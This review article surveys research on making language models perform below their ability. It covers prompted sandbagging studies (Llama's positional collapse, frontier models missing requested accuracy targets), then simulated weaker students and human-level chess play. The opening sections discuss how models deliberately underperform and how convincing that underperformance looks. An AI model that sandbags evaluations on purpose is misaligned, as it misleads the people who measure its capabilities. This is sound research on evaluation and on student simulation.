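When told to underperform, Llama gave wrong answers that clustered on the letters E and F, a pattern called positional collapse. Ordinary mistakes would be spread over the options. Llama answered E on 31.8% of the questions and F on 26.1%, up by 21 and 16 percentage points from baseline, where it used all ten letters about equally.

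Positional collapse lowers the overall score because the letter the model picks most often is usually wrong, but it raises accuracy on questions where that letter is right. Under the instruction to underperform, Llama's accuracy on physics questions rose by 32.7 points when the right answer was E and fell by 22.7 points when it was A.

Suppose a model with a baseline accuracy of 38% answers E on a random half of the questions and answers the other half sincerely. It scores 69% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.38) on questions where E is correct and 19% (0.5 × 0.38) on the rest. If each of the ten letters is correct equally often, its overall score is 24%.

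The pilot did not rule out another possible cause. MMLU-Pro lists its options in a fixed order, so the most tempting wrong answers may have happened to be at E and F. Cacioli (2026) checked this in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* by giving the same three models the same 2,000 questions again, with the options in their original order and then rotated by one to nine places. For example, the content of option B might move to G.

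When told to underperform, Llama favored the same letters after the options were rotated. It answered E on 51.2% of the questions in the original order and 49.9% after the rotation, and the shares of F and G hardly changed. Its accuracy in the original order fell from 38.0% to 21.7%. With rotated options, it got 72.1% right when the right answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. The simple case above gives 69% accuracy when the right answer is at E and 19% when it is at any other letter, so Llama was probably not answering the rest of the questions sincerely, and it also overused F and G.

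Rotation did not significantly change any model's accuracy under the ordinary prompt, so the rotated questions were not harder in themselves. The instruction to underperform again had little effect on Qwen, whose accuracy went from 45.1% to 43.8%, while Phi's went from 43.0% to 40.5%.

The results for individual questions were less clear. If Llama chose purely by letter, it should give the same letter before and after the rotation. Cacioli's preregistered rule required this on more than half of the questions, but it happened on 37.3%. On 19.7%, Llama chose the same content in its new position, and on the remaining 43.0% it did neither, so the result was ambiguous under that rule.

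Even the 37.3% is weak evidence that Llama fixed on a letter for each question, because two unrelated sets of answers with the same letter shares would agree on about 31% of the questions. Llama therefore had a strong and stable bias towards E over the whole test, but the content still affected which questions got an E. In a repeat with random sampling instead of greedy decoding, the share of unchanged letters dropped to 18.1%, while E and F remained the most common answers.

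Some results differed between the pilot and the rotated test. Phi seemed to favour J in the pilot, but its most common letter in the rotated test was D. Llama's share of E answers was 20 percentage points higher in the rotated test, although the model, questions and greedy decoding were the same, so some other detail of the set-up probably matters. Because E always labels the fifth option, the rotation cannot show whether Llama prefers the letter or the position.

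A model with positional collapse could still hit a target between chance and its baseline by choosing its favourite letter on the right share of the questions. That letter would replace the random guess in the mixing rule. Cacioli's prompts to Llama did not specify what share to use.

### More specific instructions

An instruction more precise than "underperform" might produce a more controlled failure. *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (Cacioli, 2026) tested six instructions of increasing precision on Llama-3-8B and its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, using the same 2,000 questions as before. The table gives each model's accuracy and the share of its answers that went to the letter it chose most often.

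| Instruction | Llama-3-8B: accuracy | Top letter | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy | Top letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 38.4% | 14.4% | 40.8% | 15.1% |
| Vague adversarial instruction | 29.9% | 23.2% | 32.6% | 25.0% |
| Underperform | 21.7% | 49.6% | 22.3% | 64.3% |
| Imitate lower capability | 14.2% | 53.3% | 18.5% | 72.1% |
| Answer wrongly | 13.5% | 32.7% | 18.2% | 28.7% |
| Find the right answer, then avoid it | 9.9% | 99.9% | 12.8% | 87.4% |
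| Pick the least likely option | 16.9% | 35.5% | 18.4% | 57.4% |

The two-step instruction tells the model to find the right answer and then avoid it, which is exactly what answer-aware avoidance requires. Cacioli had expected this to make models fall back partly on their favourite letters, but the collapse was almost total. Llama-3-8B answered "I" on all but a handful of the 2,000 questions, and its 9.9% accuracy is what a model would get by always choosing that letter.

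Both models also answered I every time when Cacioli gave them a prompt with the answer format but no question. The two-step instruction therefore seems to have made them fall back on a default. One possible reason is that they had to reply immediately with a single letter, so they had to find the right answer, retain it and choose another within the computation for one token. Cacioli lists this kind of overload among several explanations, along with an effect of running the models in compressed form. The study tested only one two-step wording.

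A model could favour certain letters and still take the questions into account. Under the plain instruction to underperform, Llama-3-8B was still more likely to miss the questions it had got wrong at baseline (a correlation of −0.37 between difficulty and success). This link disappeared under the two-step instruction.

The instruction to imitate lower capability came closest to having a target. Cacioli set an accuracy band of 5% to 20% for it in advance, and both models scored within it, at 14.2% and 18.5%. But the band is too wide to show that the models controlled their accuracy. It includes the 10% chance level, so a model that guessed on every question or always chose option I would also fall within it.

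All three studies have the same limits. One author ran them, though the data and code are public. The models date from 2024 and have between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters. Nearly all the results come from greedy decoding, so the models could not randomise their answers. They also could not reason before answering. Most importantly, the pilot had no numeric target.

### Asking for a percentage

Few usable experiments specify a numeric score, but one does so directly with 2026 models. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave models four-option reasoning questions and told them to answer a stated percentage correctly and the rest incorrectly. The prompt called this "a hard requirement" and explained that each question came separately, so the model had to decide each time whether to answer correctly. Unlike Cacioli's models, these could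 reason step by step before answering.

The table shows the realised accuracies. A dash means that no result is available.

| Requested accuracy | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 96.8% | 97.6% | 96.8% | 90.2% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% | 97.2% | about 90% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% | – | about 90% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% | see below | 89.6% |
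| 30% | 5.2% | 1.2% | – | – |
| 20% | 1.2% | – | – | – |

None of the three large models came within 15 points of any target. Claude scored 38 points above the 60% target and about 18 points below the 40% target. Its average absolute error was 23 points over all five requests, and Gemini's was 26 over four. Luck cannot explain errors this large, because each of the three models received 250 questions, and a model with a true rate of 60% would usually score within 6 points of that rate on that many questions.

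Claude and Gemini did score lower when asked for lower scores, but the change was too large, and almost all of it came between the requests for 60% and 40%, where Claude's score fell by 76 points and Gemini's by 79. A straight line fitted to all of Claude's results has a slope of 1.9, and Gemini's has a slope of 2.1, though a straight line describes such a sudden drop poorly.

Misjudging its own ability does not explain Claude's misses well. If Claude had assumed a baseline of 100% instead of 96.8% but otherwise followed the mixing rule perfectly, it would have missed each of these targets by less than 3 points.

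A more likely cause is the difficulty with probabilities that Yang and Zhang found when they asked models to act as biased coins. Those models nearly always gave the more probable answer. By the mixing rule, Claude needed to answer about 62% of the questions sincerely to score 60%, and about 41% to score 40%. A model that always chose the more probable option would answer every question sincerely when aiming for 60% and none when aiming for 40%.

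The match is good at both ends of the range and looser in the middle. At the 40% request, Claude's score is what it would get by answering a little under a quarter of the questions sincerely, so it did not simply fail them all. Neither group of researchers makes this connection, and Gan and colleagues did not test any cause. The models may instead be reluctant to give wrong answers until the prompt asks for mostly wrong ones. Requests for 45%, 49%, 51% and 55% would help separate the two explanations, because only a coin-like rule predicts a jump very near one half.

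The lowest scores show that Claude and Gemini could tell which answers were right. A score of 1.2% means 3 correct answers out of 250, while always choosing D, the least common correct answer, would have scored about 24%. Cacioli's small models never scored significantly below chance when told to underperform. Model size may partly explain the difference, but Gan and colleagues also let their models reason and explicitly asked for incorrect answers.

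This ability did not let Claude control its score. When asked for 20%, it should have got 50 of the 250 questions right, but it got 3. For somebody who wanted a believable weak test-taker, this would be worse than no change at all, since no weak test-taker scores 1.2% on four-option questions.

The accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, hardly changed. It scored 89.6% when asked for 40%, about 50 points above the target. The reason is unclear, as it was for the older Qwen model.

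The results for GPT-5.6 are incomplete. Gan and colleagues write that they stopped its run after the baseline and the 80% request, but in a separate comparison of wordings they report that it stayed at its ceiling, apparently 97.6%, when asked for 40%. These statements conflict, so the figure is weak evidence that GPT-5.6 was unaffected by a request that made Claude and Gemini fail most of the test.

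Gan and colleagues also score the models against a different target from the one in the prompt. The prompt asks for a percentage of all the questions, but they measure the miss against that percentage of the model's baseline, so a request for 80% gives Claude a target of 77%. For the large models, the difference is at most about 3 points, which is trivial next to errors of this size but would matter when comparing models that came close.

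The experiment covers only one kind of test, with a single run per condition. It is also a hard version of the task, because a model cannot keep a tally across separate conversations. Gan and colleagues did not try putting the whole test in one conversation. That might have brought Claude and Gemini closer to their targets, since making all the flips in one reply helped in the coin experiments.

Other wordings changed the score more than the requested number did. GPT-5.6 stayed at 97.6% when told to imitate a model with 1 to 2 billion parameters or to answer on first instinct, but dropped to 32.0% when told to answer as a beginner student. That last prompt named no score. Describing a student's level does not work reliably either. When the prompt gave a skill level on a scale of 1 to 5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still scored between 89.7% and 98.7% on the algebra questions in *From Mastery Profile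 to Simulated Response*.

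## Prompts that ask for the level of a weaker student

One reason education researchers want a model to answer like a weaker student is to test exam questions. Exam writers need to know how hard a question is before they use it, and they usually find out by giving it to real students. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Take Out Your Calculators* that such pilot studies can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. They used a small model on one graphics processor to simulate 300 students answering 631 questions, which took under five hours.

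The other is to train teachers. As Apartsin and colleagues point out, a trainee may see a pupil have a particular difficulty with fractions and never see that difficulty again under comparable conditions. A simulated pupil could show it as often as the trainee needs.

Unlike experiments that just tell a model to underperform, this research can use real students' answers to set a target that anyone can check. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests representative samples of American students in grades 4, 8 and 12. For the questions it releases, it publishes the share of students who chose each option. Averaging the share of correct answers across questions gives a target accuracy for an average student, and the shares for individual questions show which ones a simulated class should find hard.

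### Ability and difficulty on one scale

A pupil's score depends on the test as well as on the pupil. *Item response theory* separates the two by giving each pupil an ability, *θ*, and each question a difficulty, *b*, on the same scale. In its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between them:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*))

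If a question has a difficulty of −1, the average pupil, with an ability of 0, has a 73% chance of getting it right. A pupil with an ability of −1 has a 50% chance, and one with an ability of −2 has a 27% chance.

The target accuracy for a given level of ability therefore depends on how difficult the test is. The pupil with an ability of −1 should score 50% on a test of questions like this one, but only 27% if every question has a difficulty of 0. A model that scored 50% on both tests would be imitating a pupil with an ability of −1 on the first and a pupil with an ability of 0 on the second.

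The formula doesn't account for guessing, so on a multiple-choice test it can predict a below-chance score for a very weak student.

### Where models land among real pupils

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, used the Rasch model to place 11 language models on the same scale as American pupils. They took 249 mathematics questions and 240 reading questions from NAEP and worked out each question's difficulty from the share *p* of pupils who got it right:

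*b* ≈ ln[(1 − *p*) / *p*]

They then estimated each model's ability from its right and wrong answers and converted that estimate to a percentile. A model at the 50th percentile does as well as the average pupil in that grade.

The models answered once under an ordinary prompt and again under prompts that told them to act as an average student in the relevant grade. The table gives the percentiles for five of the models with and without the grade-level prompt. The target is always the 50th percentile.

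| | Maths, grade 4 | Maths, grade 8 | Reading, grade 4 | Reading, grade 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 98.9 → 98.3 | 98.5 → 99.5 | 99.3 → 99.9 | 99.1 → 98.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.6 → 97.6 | 98.9 → 98.0 | 99.9 → 99.9 | 96.7 → 92.7 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 89.0 → 44.7 | 70.8 → 11.7 | 99.7 → 61.8 | 98.2 → 65.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.7 → 58.9 | 43.5 → 49.0 | 94.3 → 67.9 | 84.8 → 69.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6 → 18.5 | 99.3 → 22.5 | 98.2 → 5.2 | 98.2 → 7.8 |

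The prompt hardly changed the scores of o3-mini or Llama-3.1-70B. It lowered Qwen's far too much. In grade 4 reading, Qwen fell from near the top of the scale to barely above random guessing, which scores at about the 4th percentile. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old model, came within 16 points of the average pupil in five of the six combinations of subject and grade, but fell to the 12th percentile in grade 8 mathematics. One model, Llama-2-13B, improved in grade 12 mathematics, rising from almost exactly average under the ordinary prompt to the 67th percentile when told to be average.

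Grade-level prompts reduced the mean distance from the 50th percentile from about 36 points to 27 across all 11 models and all six combinations of subject and grade. However, no model matched the average pupil in all six with any single prompt. SocraticLM and LearnLM-1.5-Pro, which were trained on teaching material, did no better than the general models.

Percentiles understate how much misses differ near the top of the scale, so it helps to convert one back to a score. A model at the 98.3rd percentile has an ability of about 2.1. The Rasch formula gives it an 89% chance of correctly answering a question that half of the pupils get right, a target error of about +39 points.

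The percentiles are also less precise than they look. Each grade and subject has only 61 to 106 questions, and by the usual formula for the error of a Rasch estimate, a percentile near the middle is uncertain by about 20 points either way. NAEP also publishes totals, not individual pupils' answers, so Srivatsa and colleagues had to assume the spread of the pupils' abilities. The results clearly show that Qwen missed the target and o3-mini did not move, but they don't establish that Mistral's 59 in grade 4 mathematics is worse than GPT-3.5's 45.

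Srivatsa and colleagues tried three wordings. The shortest only assigned the role. The most detailed told the model to consider whether an average student would likely get the question right, then answer correctly if so and otherwise give the most likely wrong answer. This wording changed the models' positions most, but it did not always bring them closest to the average.

A model that followed the detailed wording perfectly could still be far from the target. It would correctly answer every question that most pupils get right and get the rest wrong. On a test where 70% of pupils answer each question correctly, it would score 100%. Yang and Zhang found a similar all-or-nothing pattern when models acted as biased coins, but here the prompt requires it.

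### The right order at the wrong level

Srivatsa and colleagues always prompted models to answer as the average student in the grade for which NAEP wrote the question. Their results therefore cannot show whether a model scores higher on the same questions when told to answer as a better student.

Acquaye and colleagues varied the level of student that models were told to imitate. NAEP sorts students into four groups (Below Basic, Basic, Proficient and Advanced) and describes what each group can do. They put these descriptions into prompts and had ten open models answer 631 NAEP mathematics questions as students from each group. A full simulated class had 75 Below Basic students, 105 Basic, 75 Proficient and 45 Advanced.

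Accuracy rose with each level, and the estimated abilities rose most sharply between Basic and Proficient. Acquaye and colleagues suggest that the descriptions caused this jump, because they portray Basic students as struggling once problems become complex. The researchers chart the rise in accuracy but don't give a number for each level or compare it with the accuracy of real pupils at that level. Their results therefore show that the models put the four levels in the right order, but not that they matched the accuracy of real pupils at any level.

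The researchers mainly wanted to predict how hard each question is. For every question, they compared the share of the simulated class that got it right with the share of real pupils who did. The correlation ranged from 0.42 to 0.78, depending on the model and grade. Three Gemma models from Google were not the best of the ten at mathematics, but averaging their predictions raised the correlation to 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12.

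Simply asking the same models what percentage of students would get a question right failed, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.14. This failure may not be general, since *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* reports an average correlation of 0.41 when different models rated the difficulty of math questions from the SAT, an American college admission test.

The high correlations may not hold for other questions either. On 150 British mathematics questions from the learning platform Eedi, the correlation was only 0.31 for one of the Gemma models. NAEP questions are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Acquaye and colleagues reply that a model that had memorised NAEP's statistics would have done well when asked for the percentages directly. This is a fair point, but it does not explain the drop on the British questions.

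Acquaye and colleagues chose correlation because they wanted to know which questions are harder than others. Correlation doesn't measure whether scores are at the right level. Suppose real students in the four groups score 30%, 50%, 70% and 85%, and simulated students score 80%, 85%, 91% and 97%. The correlation is above 0.99, yet the simulated Below Basic students score 50 points too high, and simulated scores rise by only about 0.3 points for each one-point rise in real scores. This can easily happen when a strong model makes only a few extra mistakes for each step down in the requested level, which puts the groups in the right order but leaves every score too high.

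Researchers can't use item response theory to detect that a simulated class is too strong if they fit the model only to simulated answers. The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 2 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the probabilities. A class that is much too strong therefore looks the same as an ordinary class taking an easy test. Srivatsa and colleagues avoided this by calculating the difficulties from real pupils' answers.

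Models told to answer as students of different levels often fail even to score in the right order. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) told 42 models to answer 793 Cambridge English reading questions as a weak, an average and a good student. Only 8 models scored lowest as the weak student and highest as the good one. We would expect 7 to do so if the order were random, since three scores can be ordered in six ways.

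The average gap in accuracy between the good and the weak student was 0.56 percentage points. GPT-5.5 scored 96.1% as the weak student, 96.0% as the average one and 96.3% as the good one. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the larger gaps, scoring 83.2%, 85.9% and 88.9%, but its score as the weak student was still only about 9 points below its baseline of 91.8%.

Chen and colleagues kept the descriptions short to see how a model interprets the word "weak" by itself. Their prompts told the model little more than that it was a weak student with low-level English, and they acknowledge that a more detailed prompt could lower accuracy further. Acquaye and colleagues' prompts described what students at each level can do, which may be why accuracy followed the order of the levels, though the two studies also differed in subject and in most of the models.

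Besides accuracy, Acquaye and colleagues compared the wrong answers that simulated and real students chose. The simulated class's most popular wrong answer matched that of the real pupils on 31% to 47% of the questions, depending on the model. The chance rate for four-option questions is a third, not the 25% they give, because only three of the options are wrong. Some of the models therefore did no better than chance.

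A model can also make mistakes in its written reasoning and still answer correctly. When prompted to answer as a fourth-grader at the Below Basic level, Llama-3-8B wrote that 2 × 5 × 8 = 40 but still picked the right option.

*KnowledgeGain* (2026), a study of adults, shows what it can take to lower a model's performance. It compares simulated and real readers of science news on questions that allowed "I don't know" as an answer. The table shows the results as the researchers added one component at a time.

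| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real readers | 35.2% | 40.7% | 24.1% |
| Model answering directly | 91.6% | 8.4% | 0% |
| With reader personas | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0% |
| With limited memory | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0% |
| With an "I don't know" option | 52.9% | 8.5% | 38.6% |
| With verbalized sampling | 38.2% | 31.0% | 30.8% |

With personas alone, the model scored 55 points above the real readers. Adding the option to say "I don't know" lowered the share of right answers by 25 points, but it also cut the share of wrong ones to 8.5%, because the simulated readers declined to answer when they should have answered wrongly. Wrong answers became common only with verbalized sampling, in which a model writes out possible answers with a probability for each. This makes sense because models randomise badly unaided, and here the model only has to state the probabilities.

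### Naming the skills to lose

A word such as "weak" doesn't specify which questions the model should get wrong. Apartsin and colleagues specified most of this by listing the skills a pupil had kept and those the pupil lacked.

The grade 4 questions cover four skills: measurement and data, base-ten arithmetic, fractions, and operations and algebra. A pupil either has or lacks each skill, which gives 16 possible profiles. The grade 5 analysis uses three skills, which gives 8. Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-4o each answered 100 four-option questions per grade under every profile, at a temperature of zero.

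The researchers compared three kinds of prompt. In the first, they instructed the model to answer correctly where the pupil had the skill and to make consistent mistakes where the pupil lacked it. In the second, they gave only examples of right and wrong answers, taken from outside the test. The third, a hybrid prompt, combined the instructions with the examples.

The hybrid prompt had a root-mean-square error of 0.08 in grade 4 and 0.12 in grade 5. Instructions alone and examples alone gave errors between 0.46 and 0.59. A model that ignored the profile and scored 50% on every skill would have an error of 0.5, so neither instructions nor examples alone did much better than that.

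Apartsin and colleagues explain the result by saying that the instructions define the behaviour and the examples show what it looks like. This is plausible, but it does not explain why the instructions and the examples each achieved so little alone.

The low error for the hybrid prompt also hides some larger misses. Under one grade 4 profile, Claude was supposed to keep measurement and algebra and lose the other two skills. It scored 85% and 79% on the two it was supposed to keep, and those shortfalls alone put the error for that profile at 0.13 or more.

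The three models differed mainly in how well they suppressed a skill:

- Claude suppressed skills most fully. Its accuracy on missing skills was 7.6% of its baseline in grade 4 and 16.2% in grade 5, and it got no grade 4 fractions questions right when the pupil lacked that skill.
- DeepSeek, although strong at mathematics, retained more accuracy than Claude on every missing skill in grade 5 and on base-ten arithmetic in grade 4.
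- GPT-4o varied by skill. It still got 38% of the fractions questions right in grade 4 and 31% in grade 5 when the pupil was supposed to lack that skill.

GPT-4o also lost some accuracy on skills it should have kept. In grade 4, it scored 4 points below what the researchers expected from how the skills varied together, while Claude and DeepSeek scored above expectation. In grade 5, all three models scored above expectation.

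GPT-4o scored 31% in grade 5, which is close to what a pupil would score by guessing. But Claude's lower scores give a smaller RMSE, because the RMSE is calculated with a target of zero for a missing skill.

The target for each skill was all or nothing, so the model only had to recognise which skill a question needed and then get the question right or wrong. It did not need to know its baseline accuracy, keep count or randomise. The experiment does not show that Claude could get 60% of the fractions questions right, and Apartsin and colleagues leave partial mastery to future work.

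Asking a model to imitate a pupil who lacks certain skills may offer an indirect way to hit an intermediate score on a whole test. If four skills have equal numbers of questions, a pupil who has two of them should score 50%. Claude scored 85% and 79% on the two skills it kept and close to zero on the others, so it would have scored a little over 40% on such a test. The model can do this even when every question comes in a separate conversation, because whether to answer correctly depends only on the skill being tested. When Gan and colleagues instead gave Claude a numerical target of 40%, also sending each question separately, it scored 22.4%. The drawback of using four equal skills is that the target can be set only in steps of 25 points.

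### Stating how often a pupil succeeds

A prompt can also include a pupil's success rate. This is close to naming a target accuracy, although the rate is part of the pupil's description and not an instruction to the model.

*Constructing a Question-Answering Simulator through the Distillation of LLMs* (2025) uses a prompt that describes a student who "can currently answer approximately 30% of questions" on adding and subtracting integers. The prompt also gives the percentage of correct answers to the current question on the learning platform (79.25%).

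The student's low accuracy makes a right answer less likely, while the easy question makes one more likely, and the Rasch formula combines the two effects. Suppose that users of the platform get a typical question on this topic right 70% of the time. Its difficulty is then about −0.85, and a student who gets 30% of such questions right has an ability of about −1.7. The current question is easier, with a difficulty of −1.34, so the student has about a 41% chance of getting it right. Even a model that calculated this chance would still need some way to answer correctly about four times in ten.

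Jiang and colleagues tested role-play with much fuller records. The evidence for one third-grader included 80% accuracy on 30 earlier questions, but only 43% on word problems, and a note that accuracy dropped on harder questions. They gave Qwen3.5-397B a profile drawn from such a record and had it answer new questions as that pupil.

The simulated pupils did not score at the level their records indicated. When the model role-played pupils from a profile, its scores were far too high on the Brazilian exam but too low on the third-grade mathematics questions, where the simulated pupils averaged about 50% and the real ones 83%. Competence leakage therefore cannot be the whole problem, because it would not make the model score lower than the pupils.

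The records did help the model rank the pupils. On multiple-choice mathematics questions from Eedi, the correlation between the simulated and real pupils' accuracies was 0.70 when the prompt included a profile and about zero when it only told the model to answer as a student. But the simulated accuracies still clustered around one value, so they varied less than the real ones.

HACHIMI-II, which predicts the pupil's answers from the same profile, came within 2 points of the real average on all three tests.

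In one question, pupils had to find the average speed of someone who walks 300 metres at 10 metres a minute and returns at 15 metres a minute. The real pupil got it wrong. All three role-play methods gave the correct answer, 12, while HACHIMI-II predicted that the pupil would average the two speeds and answer 12.5.

The switch from acting to predicting may not account for all of the improvement. HACHIMI-II also has the model write down the pupil's likely mistake, turns that prediction into fixed limits on the answer, and regenerates any answer that breaks them. When Jiang and colleagues removed parts of the system, they traced most of the gain to the explicit prediction of the pupil's state. But the role-playing model had the same profile of each pupil, so a lack of information about the pupils does not explain why it missed their level.

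## Models trained to perform at a weaker level

A developer can train a model to predict the answers that weaker test-takers actually gave, including their mistakes. Training changes the model more when its predictions are further off, which corrects it if it imitates a student who is too weak or too strong. A prompt can describe a weak student but doesn't provide this correction.

Suppose weak chess players find the best move in a certain kind of position 60% of the time, and a model gives that move a probability of *q*. For each recorded move, the training software computes a penalty, which is larger when the model gave the player's move a lower probability. With all the other moves lumped together, the average penalty is

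penalty = −0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*)

When *q* is 0.9, which is too high for these players, the average penalty is 0.98. The penalty is lowest, at 0.67, when *q* is 0.6. Training therefore pushes *q* towards the players' real success rate, whether the model starts out too strong or too weak.

A model trained to play at a weaker level also doesn't have to randomise on request, which prompted models do badly. The software samples each move from the model's probabilities, so the model plays the best move about 60% of the time without keeping count. At a temperature of zero, it would play the best move every time.

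### Playing at a requested rating

Chess suits this kind of training because websites publish millions of games by players of known strength. The usual measure of strength is the Elo rating, which runs from about 500 for beginners to 3,000 for top professionals. The difference *D* between two ratings predicts the stronger player's score, with a draw counting as half a win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

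Under the Elo system, players with equal ratings should score 50% against each other, and a player rated 200 points higher should score 76%. The Rasch formula for exam questions uses the same curve, with 174 Elo points equal to one unit of ability. Asking a model to play at a rating of 1,000 therefore implies a target score of 50% against people rated 1,000.

Ordinary chess engines are made weaker by adding noise. Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any human, scores every candidate move and normally plays the best one. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) describes how, at lower skill levels, Stockfish adds random amounts to the scores of its top candidates, so it sometimes plays a worse move. The random amounts are larger at lower levels.

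This lowers the engine's results, but its mistakes are random rather than based on what people find difficult. Stockfish's lowest level is also too strong for most beginners, at roughly 1,300 Elo according to Karvonen (2024) in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*.

Allie, a chess model, learns weaker play from human games instead. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) took GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, replaced its vocabulary of words with chess moves, and trained it on 91 million fast games from the website Lichess. Each game began with two tokens for the players' ratings, and the model learned to predict the moves that followed.

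A separate token for every rating would have left too few games for each, and would have hidden the fact that 1,000 and 1,005 are almost the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore used only a weak token, which stands for 500, and a strong token, which stands for 3,000. A token is a list of numbers inside the model, so the software can blend two of them. For a rating of *k*, it computes

rating token = *γ* × weak token + (1 − *γ*) × strong token, where *γ* = (3000 − *k*) / 2500

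A player rated 1,000 is represented by a blend of 0.8 of the weak token and 0.2 of the strong one, and a player rated 2,500 by the reverse. Allie learns from the training games what sort of play goes with each blend, so at 1,000 it does not simply play 80% of its moves like a beginner and 20% like a champion.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether Allie hit the requested ratings by having it and an older system, Maia, play 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. They set the rating to match each opponent's, so a system that hit it exactly would always score 50%. Some versions of Allie also used search, exploring possible continuations before choosing a move. The adaptive version searched more when Allie predicted that a person would think for longer.

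| | Rating achieved against 1,100-rated players | Rating achieved against 2,500-rated players | Average miss | Largest miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allie, rating token only | 1,134 | 2,136 | 127 | 351 |
| Allie with fixed search | 1,180 | 2,318 | 80 | 166 |
| Allie with adaptive search | 1,196 | 2,528 | 49 | 95 |
| Maia | 1,251 | 2,138 | 146 | 336 |

A miss of 49 points means an expected score of 57% or 43% instead of 50%. Some of the miss is probably luck. If the games were spread evenly over the five participating systems and eight groups of opponents, each system played about 187 games per group, which gives each rating a margin of error of around 50 points either way.

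Search mostly helped Allie match the strongest players. With the rating token alone, Allie roughly matched players rated below 2,100 but scored only 11.1% against those above 2,400. It wasn't strong enough without search, much as a model with a baseline accuracy of 30% can't score 50%. The token alone worked best for imitating weak players. Against 1,100-rated players, it came within about 35 rating points of their level, while adaptive search missed by about 95.

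These ratings can be rough. A version that always took the most probable move had its setting fixed at 2,500, but its measured rating was 1,799 against the weakest opponents and 2,260 against the strongest. Part of this gap probably comes from the measure, because it is hard to tell how much stronger a player is when they win nearly every game. Ratings based on scores near 50% are more reliable.

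Allie hits its targets far better than the prompted models that Gan and colleagues asked for a percentage, but the comparison favours Allie. Each of its training games included the players' ratings, whereas Claude and Gemini had to infer what 40% meant from a written instruction. Allie also works only for chess, and its target must be given as a rating rather than a written instruction.

### Making the same mistakes

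A system that scores 50% against 1,100-rated chess players may not play like them, since an engine could reach that score by mixing brilliant moves with random blunders. One of Allie's opponents praised its "human mistakes" and contrasted them with the "absurd mistakes" of Stockfish at level 1, although the players knew they were facing a program.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often each system's most probable move was the one a person had played in the same position, a form of item-level match. The rate was 55.7% for Allie and 51.6% for Maia. Adaptive search made Allie's level much more accurate, cutting its average rating error from 127 points to 49, but barely changed its agreement with human moves, which rose to 55.9%.

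Agreement on moves also measures agreement on mistakes imperfectly, since strong and weak players often make the same obvious move. A system given only a player's rating could not reach 100% agreement, because players with the same rating choose different moves.

*StudentSim* trains a separate simulator for each person. Most people leave too few records to train one on those alone. In its collection of essays by learners of English, the median learner wrote three. The method therefore fine-tunes a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on the pooled records of many people, so that it learns which mistakes are common. It then continues training on one person's records.

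For chess, the pooled stage used 100,000 records from 100 players, and the individual stage used 1,000 records from each of 30 other players. The mathematics simulators had less data, with 23,400 pooled records from 200 students and about 150 records from each of 15 other students. The tests used each person's later records, which were not in the training data.

The researchers compared the simulators with GPT-5.4, GPT-4o and Maia-2. The two GPT models received a profile of each person in the prompt. Maia-2 is a chess model that predicts human moves from a position and the players' ratings. For chess and mathematics, the table gives the share of moves or answers that matched the real person's. For the essays, it gives a score for how well the rate and types of error matched.

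| | Chess | English essays | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| StudentSim | 51.5% | 0.56 | 63.8% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 23.2% | 0.51 | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 21.6% | 0.47 | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | – | 0.51 | 49.2% |
| Maia-2 | 45.4% | – | – |

The large lead over GPT-5.4 in chess may exaggerate the benefit of training. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a much older OpenAI model, matched 53.7% of human moves in Zhang and colleagues' test, where it received the game so far in standard chess notation. The two tests used different players and positions, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a general model can evidently predict players' moves quite well without being specifically trained to imitate them. GPT-5.4's low score may be partly due to the form of the prompt or to chat training.

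The lead in mathematics is only 2.6 points. With 15 students and 66 questions each, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points if we treat the two sets of answers as independent, so the lead could be due to chance. As with any raw agreement rate, a model can also score higher just by answering more questions correctly.

Maia-2 and the individual simulators differ most clearly when people of similar strength disagree. In one position, three players in the test each made a different move. Maia-2 predicted the same move for all of them, while StudentSim predicted each player's move correctly. This example was hand-picked, but the higher average in chess suggests that the individual training helped more generally.

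The simulators also learned to respond to a tutor. After the tutor explained a mistake, the simulators gave the corrected answer about 91% of the time in chess and 92% in mathematics. *StudentSim* counts this as success, even though a real student might have stayed confused. A simulator could therefore start a lesson at the right level but improve too quickly.

Records of real mistakes can also be used without training. HACHIMI-II leaves the model unchanged and has it predict a student's answers instead of role-playing the student, and it still came close to the real students' average scores.

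HACHIMI-II does less well at making mistakes where real students make them. Jiang and colleagues also had it predict what students would write next in recorded tutoring sessions, 17,256 times on Eedi and 917 times on Khan Academy. When the real student made a mistake, the role-playing models made an error 7% to 18% of the time. HACHIMI-II made an error in 52% of these cases on Eedi and 76% on Khan Academy.

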